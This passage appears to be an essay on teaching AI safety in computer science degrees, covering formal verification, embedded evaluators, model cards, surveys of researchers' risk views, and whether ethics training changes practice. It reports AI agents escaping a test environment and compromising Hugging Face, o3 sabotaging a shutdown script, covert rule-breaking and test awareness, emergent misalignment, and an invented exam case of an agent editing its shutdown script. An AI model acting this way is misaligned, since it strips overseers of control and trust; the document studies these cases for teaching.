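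AI has made it much easier to prove properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

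The proofs come to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but a program called Rocq can check every step. Students therefore need less practice in writing long proofs by hand and more in reading the specification to see what it leaves out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply to 239 specified entry points and to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. If a hospital's program calls some other part of a library, the proof may not cover that call. Most hospital servers also use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that engineers produced with the help of AI models and that covers one complete x86 program. Both projects analyse the compiled program, so a bug in the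 compiler can't undermine the result.

The largest gap is that these proofs mainly rule out crashes and memory errors. A proved program can still return the wrong patient's record, as a memory-safe one can. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break unstated rules for how software should work, but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A fuller specification can rule out some of these bugs. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

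Nobody can write a full specification of a good medical answer, so the hospital's developer can't prove that her model always gives one. She could specify the ordinary code around the model and prove that this code never passes on a record the doctor isn't permitted to see. That guarantee would hold regardless of the model's output, as long as the list of permissions was correct. In class, an instructor could hand out a program that has been proved to meet its specification but still does the wrong thing, and ask students to find the line missing from the specification.

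### Checking work that AI produced

Formal methods are optional in CS2023. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper from the National University of Singapore (NUS) and Google, gives them a larger role. It proposes that degrees focus more on understanding and verifying what AI produces. Thirty academics and industry practitioners discussed the idea for three days in November 2025, and 60 students and recent graduates met for a day in January 2026.

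The white paper describes a "verification spectrum" that runs from code review and testing at the informal end, through tools that analyse code without running it, to formal proof. In one suggested assignment, students have AI write code for a large open-source project, then check it with several of these methods. In another, they work backwards from a finished program to its specification. Instructors could add such exercises to existing courses in small pieces, which the participants called "breadcrumbs", so departments would not need to make room for a new course.

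The proposal also cites a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues of nearly 1,000 students learning school mathematics. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice sessions, but 17 per cent worse than other students in an examination without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The trial is indirect evidence about programming, but it suggests that students should do some work unaided before they supervise an AI that does it for them.

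Nobody has yet tested the proposed curriculum, and the participants had chosen to attend. Neither workshop clearly distinguished reading code from proving it correct, so a department could adopt "verification" as a goal and teach little more than a quick review. Most of the suggested exercises also concern code. According to the white paper, standard degrees rarely teach students to evaluate AI components whose output varies, and the sample-size exercise would help teach this.

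### Letting outsiders check a developer's claims

Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to move from general principles to claims that others could hold them to. They point out that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of its publicity. Their ten recommendations include paying people who find faults, sharing reports of incidents, keeping records that let an investigator trace an accident, and giving academics enough computing power to check companies' results. Their recommendation on outside audits is only to form a task force to study how to run and fund them.

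Outside checking has grown quickly since then, especially in the past year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research argued in September that assessors need to be inside the company, partly because a model can do harm there long before release and partly because the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR in October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people now work in the company's offices. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

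The terms vary considerably. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement. The later terms appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessment | Access | Terms or plans for publication |
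|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model and its raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report |
| METR on Anthropic, October 2026 | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use, within set limits, for four months | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
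| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations, for six weeks | Transluce plans to share its findings with the public |

Critics think OpenAI's programme is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in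 September.

These arrangements are also voluntary. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. A company that chooses its checkers can avoid one it expects to be critical, though that may not be why Anthropic declined.

Few students will work as embedded assessors, but all can learn to write claims that an assessor could check. "Our model is safe for hospitals" is too vague to test. The developer could instead write that two pharmacists reviewed the model's answers to 2,995 questions, drawn at random from those doctors asked in March, and found no dose above the recommended maximum. An outsider would then know which records to request and what would disprove the claim. Students could rewrite vague claims from company websites in this way,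 then list the evidence each new version needs.

### Documents that students can write

Developers have several standard documents for disclosing how they built and tested a system. Any of them can become an assignment, and the best assignments are those a marker can check against facts.

| Document | Main contents | How to mark a student's version |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains, and which uses suit it | Use data with a hidden problem, such as a missing age group, and see whether she reports it |
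| Model card | A model's intended uses, training and test data, results for different groups, and limitations | Have another student try to reproduce the main result from the card alone |
| System card | The tests, safeguards and remaining risks of a model or a whole product | Compare each claim with the test logs |
| Incident report | What happened and when, who suffered harm, the cause, the response and what remains unknown | Give her raw logs from a staged incident and check her account against the real sequence |

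A real system card shows students details that they might otherwise leave out. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, names the earlier model to compare it with. For incident reports, Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity tests is a useful example because the company later changed its explanation. In their own reports, students should separate what the logs show from what they think caused the incident.

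Early research suggests these documents can help their readers. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd asked 23 engineers to think aloud while working with a dataset with deliberate ethical problems. The 11 who received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. The study was small, and because it tested reading a datasheet, it can't show that students learn the same thing by writing one.

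Developers often leave the information a safety reviewer most needs out of their model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from the Hugging Face website in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. An instructor who marks model cards only on overall impression would reward the same omissions.

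Newer work examines the content of disclosures more closely. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company item by item, and gives it 0 for explaining how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had stated that the data came from the public internet, from partners, and from users and human trainers, but a reader can't tell from this which partners supplied data or how much came from each source. An instructor could mark students' disclosures the same way, which is quick and fairly consistent. However, this measures how much a student discloses, so a complete model card could score well even if it were false.

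To judge whether a document is accurate, someone has to compare it with the evidence. METR did this for part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at the time was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.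 The public wording was arguably accurate, but it left out the uncertainty, which matters a lot when an estimate is so close to a threshold. Students could practise on a similar case by summarising a long private report in one paragraph that the public could rely on.

### What to keep secret

A developer sometimes has good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. A hospital must also protect its patients' privacy. Keeping test questions secret can also protect the quality of a test, since future models may train on any questions the developer publishes.

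Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's October assessment, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what a well-informed outsider concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. METR's own staff were uncertain about that reasoning because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

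A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He was right to separate publication from confidential sharing, because material that would help competitors if published need not help them if only a few legislators read it. But every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and the committee would probably need expert help to interpret evidence that METR itself found ambiguous.

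Students should therefore learn to choose an audience for each piece of information rather than only decide whether to publish it. Suppose the hospital's developer finds a hidden instruction that makes her model reveal other patients' records. She should tell the supplier and the hospital's security team at once, and give the regulator the details in confidence if the law requires it. She could tell patients promptly whether anyone saw their records, and publish the exact wording of the attack only after the supplier has fixed the fault. In her public report, she should say that she left something out, who asked her to, and whether her conclusions depend on the missing information.

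## Whether and how to teach the arguments for misalignment risk

Teachers can cover security and testing without deciding how dangerous AI may become. Misalignment is harder to teach because experts disagree widely about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from under 0.01 per cent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates cover only human extinction, while others also include a permanent loss of human control.

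Practitioners will come across this dispute at work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the most advanced AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development may speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. A graduate who joins one of these companies needs to be able to judge her colleagues' reasons, whether or not they are right. That is a good reason to teach the argument, but how to teach it fairly is a separate question.

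### Four premises that students can assess

The argument is easier to teach in parts, because a student can accept some and reject others.

The argument starts from the premise that developers reward what they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. If a hospital rewards its booking agent for short waiting lists, the agent can succeed by cancelling appointments. A model can understand what its developers want and still pursue whatever training rewarded. This is a response to the objection that language models learn from human writing and so have a good idea of what people mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a Harvard event where Greg Kestin put a similar objection to Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI would kill everyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and compromised Hugging Face,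 a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its development of frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

The next premise is that training may instil aims nobody chose, even if the objective is sound. Suppose every urgent referral in the training data carries a red flag. A model that learns to put flagged patients first will look just like one that puts urgent patients first, until a doctor forgets to flag an urgent case. Sceptics can object to the word "aim", since a model may pick up many separate habits without pursuing anything consistently. In the research on emergent misalignment that Harvard's applicants had to reproduce, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then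 gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. The premise gets some support from this result, because the training had a much broader effect than its content would suggest, but so does the sceptics' objection, because most of the answers were still normal.

Instrumental convergence is the premise that many aims favour the same intermediate steps, such as keeping resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, an agent that makes bookings can't finish them if somebody turns it off. However, an agent that cares only about today's bookings gains little from still running tomorrow, and developers can train a model to accept being stopped. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's published rules already forbid its models to resist shutdown. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's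 o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. It did so far more often without that instruction. This suggests that instructions reduce sabotage but don't always prevent it. The experiment doesn't show whether o3 was avoiding shutdown or just trying to finish its task.

The last premise is that a capable system may hide what it is doing. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), that much of the evidence comes from anecdotes and staged scenarios without proper controls. They compare this work to research in the 1970s that credited apes with language too readily. OpenAI and Apollo Research published some of the better evidence that year. They measured how often o3 secretly broke rules or withheld information across a range of tests, then trained it not to. The rate fell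 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better partly for that reason.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why experts are so far apart. If a student gives each of the four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four hold is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66 per cent. At 70 per cent each it is 24 per cent, and at 30 per cent each it is below 1 per cent. Students should also notice that multiplying all four numbers may understate the danger, because a system could do great harm without hiding anything, or overstate it, because even a hostile system would have to defeat the people trying to stop it. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cautions that AI's recent results do not by themselves show that general intelligence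 is accelerating under its own power.

### Whether sceptics have heard the argument

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tested how well AI experts know the ideas behind the arguments for misalignment risk. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, compared with 47 per cent for the alignment problem, and 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of the term at all.

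Some of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation. In the same survey, 41 per cent had either never heard of Markov random fields, a long-established tool of machine learning, or only heard of them. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. An examiner should therefore ask students to explain the idea and give few marks for knowing the term.

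Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.04.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may have come first. The safety researchers in the sample alone could also account for most of the correlation. They made up about 9 per cent of respondents, and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. If nearly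 all of them knew the term well, and knowledge and concern were unrelated among everyone else, a rough calculation puts the overall correlation between −0.15 and −0.2.

Field also ran an experiment, which separates cause from effect better. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology: one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts very rapid AI progress. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant.

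If ignorance of the argument were the main cause of scepticism, a clear summary by Russell should have reduced it. Some readers understood their text and rejected it for a reason. One complained that the writer extended a trend line without asking what might stop it. But the experiment was too small to settle the question. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could reliably have detected only a large effect, perhaps half a point to a full point on the five-point scale. A reading of under five minutes is also a poor test of what a course could do.

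### How the question changes the answer

A teacher who wants to tell students what AI researchers believe has to choose between surveys that seem to conflict. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that the team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and 4.0 per cent named alignment and control.

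For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for predictions, including the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Survey | What researchers had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Give a probability of extinction or similar | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
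| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Name their single greatest worry | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field, 2025 | Agree or disagree that people overstate catastrophic risks | 43% agreed |
| Field, 2025 | Agree or disagree that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks | 77% agreed |

These results are compatible. A researcher may put a 5 per cent chance on extinction, think that newspapers exaggerate it, want colleagues to work on it and still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. The UCL figure of 3 per cent also depends on how the team categorised the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. The team put answers about human disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified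 safety fears in separate categories. All five categories together come to 12 per cent at most, and less if some answers fell under more than one, so most researchers named something else.

The two large survey teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some assumed machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

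Katja Grace, who led that survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5 per cent among people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines, so worried volunteers can't have produced it. These points answer the charge that only alarmed researchers took part well, but they do less to address Dietterich's complaint about framing. Grace accepts that forecasts change with the wording and that nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. In another survey she cites, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million when people answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

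Grace also puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 per cent. The figures differ because 7.6 per cent of the 99,516 people the UCL team invited started the survey, but only 4.3 per cent were included in the analysis. About 15 per cent of the people Grace invited answered at least one question, so both surveys missed most of the field, though the UCL survey missed more.

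To let students see the effect of wording for themselves, a teacher could give a random half of the class the UCL question and the other half the probability question, then ask each half to write a headline about what the class believes. The exercise takes ten minutes and doesn't require anyone to decide who is right.

Teachers also need to say when these results were collected, because both large surveys came before the incidents of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That question was about policy, so the answers can't show how much their estimates of the risk have changed. Pollsters find the same spread among the public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five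 American polls, each worded differently, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

### When teaching becomes advocacy

The Harvard event shows how quickly newcomers can change their minds. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Surveys from before and after the event could be matched for 89 people, whose average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 who had heard little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

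Kestin and Soares's study had no comparison group, and Soares was also the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have given the answer they thought he wanted. This may be partly why the audience changed their views while Field's participants, who mostly knew machine learning well and read alone, did not.

Teachers should pay particular attention to the newcomers' confidence, which rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour of discussion. The newcomers had no time to check what they heard. Students in a compulsory module are often newcomers too, and they also can't leave, and the speaker will mark their work.

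A teacher can state a strong view without turning the class into advocacy. It becomes advocacy if she leaves out the best objections, or if students have to agree with her to do well. The same applies to a lecturer who dismisses the whole subject as science fiction in one sentence. Recruitment is another warning sign. A voluntary club like Brown's can reasonably steer people towards careers in AI safety, but a required course should not.

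Quoting famous people can also turn into advocacy, because it offers their reputation in place of an argument. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Klainerman collects other estimates, including one above 10 per cent within a decade from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and one of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI. Students should know that such people are worried, but LeCun is also famous and disagrees, so counting names can't settle the question. Students should ask which premise each expert accepts and why.

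Assigned debates like Princeton's would help bring out the objections. Teachers could also poll the class anonymously before and after the module, as long as they don't treat a shift in opinion in either direction as success. If nearly everyone changes their view in the same direction, they should ask a colleague who disagrees with them to review the readings.

### An examination question that both sides can pass

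Examiners can mark reasoning without marking belief if they ask students to interpret a result and make a decision. In one invented case, a hospital's booking agent earns a higher score for each appointment it books. Testers tell it that a script will stop it after ten minutes. In 9 of 100 runs, the agent edits the script so that it can keep working. When the testers add an instruction to let the script run, this happens in 1 of 100 runs. One manager concludes that the agent wants to survive, while another calls the result a bug with no wider meaning.

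| Task | Marks | What earns them | What earns none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the premise that the result bears on most and explain how | 4 | Linking the edit to a goal that shutdown would interrupt | Using the term "instrumental convergence" without explaining it |
| Explain the result without a wish to survive, and design a test of that explanation | 6 | A test whose possible results would point in different directions | "Run it more times" |
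| Advise the hospital whether to use the agent | 5 | A decision that fits the figures, with conditions the hospital could meet | A general statement that AI is safe or dangerous |
| Give the best objection to that advice, and the evidence that would change it | 5 | An objection that an opponent would accept as her own | An objection that nobody holds |

A sceptical student might write that the agent was only trying to book more appointments, as its score encouraged it to. To test this, she would give it an empty booking list, so it had nothing to gain by staying on. If it still edited the script, that would count against her explanation. She would let the hospital use the agent, provided that the shutdown script ran on a separate computer the agent couldn't reach. She would give as the best objection to her view that an agent can be hard to stop without wanting to survive. She gets 16 marks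 out of 20, losing some because she treats 1 in 100 as negligible, when an agent run 50 times a day would block its own shutdown about every second day.

A worried student could propose the same test but advise the hospital to wait. She would argue that the agent interfered with its own shutdown while pursuing an ordinary goal, and that a more capable agent might get around a separate computer. She would acknowledge, as the best objection to her view, that a single sentence cut the number of such runs from 9 to 1, so better training might remove the problem. A thousand clean runs on varied tasks would change her mind. She would also get 16 marks, losing some for generalising from one agent to all future systems.

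Both students would meet any sensible pass mark, although they give the hospital opposite advice. A student who wrote only that AI will inevitably escape, or that software can't want anything, would fail.

Examiners' own beliefs can still affect the marks they give under the marking scheme. An examiner who is worried about misalignment may find a cautious answer more thoughtful without noticing that this is because they agree with it. The university could have a sceptic and a worried colleague mark the same scripts separately, and rewrite the scheme if their marks differ according to the student's conclusion.

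### What biology can offer

Dual-use research, which people could use to help or to harm, is a comparable subject in the life sciences. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill some vaccinated mice. Others might have applied the method to a human virus. Students can discuss whether the scientists should have published, and what they could have checked before they began, without first agreeing on the probability of a biological attack. AI teachers can use the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in the same way.

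Few biology students got such lessons in the 2000s. Giulio Mancini and James Revill surveyed life science degrees at 57 European universities in 2008 and found a specific module on biosecurity at only three, all of which made it optional. Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, who ran discussion seminars for working life scientists in the same decade, found that many participants had barely come across the subject. In the United States, a federal policy issued in 2014 required institutions to train researchers who worked with any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins, which left out most biologists.

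Evidence on the effects of this teaching is thinner. Evaluators have mostly asked participants what they knew or thought soon after a course, and have seldom studied what they later did in the laboratory. In a survey that the US National Research Council published in 2009, about 15 per cent of the life scientists who replied reported changing their work because of dual-use concerns, for example by avoiding certain projects. But most of those invited did not reply, and the survey can't show that any course caused the changes. As with Field's correlation, people who were already concerned may have both learned more and acted differently.

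The comparison with biology has limits. Governments have built biological weapons, so a biology teacher doesn't have to persuade anyone that misuse is possible. An AI teacher can point to real incidents but not to a catastrophe, so she has to spend more time on whether small failures would grow into large ones. Misalignment also differs from dual-use research in that the harm might come from the system itself rather than from what other people do with a scientist's work.

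The European survey is another reason to make the lesson compulsory. A department could fit it into two hours of a required machine learning course, with one hour on the premises and the objections to them, and one on a case like the booking agent.

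## Whether training changes what practitioners do

A student can write an excellent exam answer about the booking agent and, two years later, release a similar agent without testing whether anyone can stop it. She may have forgotten the lesson, or remembered it but skipped the test to meet a deadline. Transfer means using at work what one learned in training, and if it is poor, a better syllabus will do little to help patients.

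### Four levels of evidence

Evaluators often sort evidence about training into four levels, a scheme Donald Kirkpatrick published in 1959. The table shows how the levels apply to a course on testing medical models.

| Level | What evaluators ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Did participants like the course? | The hospital's developer gives it five stars |
| Knowledge | Did they learn from it? | She can explain why she should test on the hospital's own records |
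| Behaviour | Do they work differently? | She tests on those records, although it delays the release by a week |
| Outcomes | Is there less harm? | Fewer patients get a wrong dose |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A developer may learn a rule about test records but never apply it. Even if she does apply it, she may prevent no harm, because patients are getting wrong doses from a typing error elsewhere in the hospital. Many evaluations of ethics teaching measure attitudes or confidence, which are even further from conduct than knowledge is.

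Most studies stop at the first two levels because students still in class are easy to question. Tan and colleagues' survey of their own course in Japan is typical. To measure behaviour, a researcher has to find former students at dozens of employers, get permission to look at confidential work, and estimate what those students would have done without the course. Outcomes take even longer to appear and depend on many people who never took the course.

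Medical educators have the same problem. *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?* summarises reviews of courses that teach health workers to find and judge research. Teaching improved knowledge and skills, but none of the reviews found a study that reported on participants' practice. In one review, three of four studies found that participants got better at framing questions. The only study that checked again after a year found that the improvement had gone.

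### Whether developers act on what they know

Some of the best evidence about programmers comes from an experiment that involved no teaching. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired freelancers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. They chose at random which freelancers to ask for secure password storage. A secure program stores a scrambled version of each password that is hard to reverse, so a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. The table shows how many freelancers did this in their first submission. It excludes one of the 43, who suspected the job was a study.

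| Instruction | Offered €100 | Offered €200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for secure storage | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 | 13 of 21 |
| Not asked | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 21 |

In the same team's earlier laboratory studies, 12 of 20 students stored passwords securely when asked, and none of 20 did so when not asked. More than half of the students who submitted insecure code said they would have done better for a real employer. The freelancers thought they had a real employer, but most of those not asked for security still left it out.

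One sentence in the instructions therefore made a large difference, although the sample was too small to show exactly how large. It helped freelancers who knew how to do the work but did not think it was part of the job, but not those who lacked the knowledge. Of the 13 who complied at first, five used MD5, an outdated method that attackers can often break quickly. When Naiakshina and colleagues asked 18 freelancers to fix insecure submissions, 12 succeeded. Three of the others used Base64, which only rewrites a password in different characters and can be reversed by anyone.

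The experiment also gives reason to doubt what practitioners say about how they work. Thirty freelancers said they stored passwords securely even when not told to, but 14 of them had first submitted insecure code.

This result plausibly applies to AI work too. If a hospital asks for a booking agent and says nothing about shutdown tests, a developer who knows how to run them may assume that someone else will. But a freelancer can look up the standard solution for secure password storage, while a developer whose manager writes "check the model for deception" has much less guidance.

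A general reminder may do less than a specific request. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just become lead developer at a company. About half, chosen at random, read a short version of ACM's code of ethics and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations based on online forums, earlier research and the news. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals.

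One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected an official test and reduced a car's pollution only while the test lasted. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation, seeing the code could have lowered the share willing to write the software by as much as 13 percentage points or raised it by as much as 24. The study also measured only what people said they would do, and a few minutes with a code of ethics barely counts as training. Field's experiment on AI experts' opinions had the same weakness.

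None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software, while students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing. The story may have taught them something, or students who care about ethics may follow such news. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers to see how their own decisions resemble notorious cases. Someone teaching AI practitioners could easily test this by telling a random half of a class about the cybersecurity tests that reached real companies, then giving everyone a test set-up to approve or reject a month later.

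### Ethics modules and later work

Many departments teach ethics in short modules within programming courses, hoping that repeated lessons will achieve more than a single reading. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from Northeastern University, but warns that the modules' popularity has grown faster than the evidence for them.

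Much of that evidence concerns students' attitudes to ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses: Does it Work?'* describes a study that compared students in two similar courses. One was a second-level programming course with ethics modules added in weeks 8 and 12, and the other had no such modules. The study examined students' interest in ethical issues and their confidence in handling them. *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?* (2023) says that initial studies suggest such modules can increase both. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) examined students' confidence in three computing courses, and their opinions about whether ethics belongs in the curriculum.

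In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied whether the modules had affected University of Toronto students who went on to placements in industry or research. They asked whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own, made them better at recognising ethical issues at work, and helped them deal with those issues. The results suggest that modules can have these effects, though Horton and colleagues say the question needs further study.

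This is a better test than a questionnaire on the last day of class, because the students had encountered real problems. But it relies partly on students' own accounts of whether the modules helped, and the freelancers' answers about passwords show how unreliable such accounts can be. Students may also recognise a problem but not report it, especially to a supervisor who will decide whether to offer them a job.

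### Training people who already have jobs

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 UC San Diego Health employees during their normal work. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or reveal a password. The health system had randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or about that particular email. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page.

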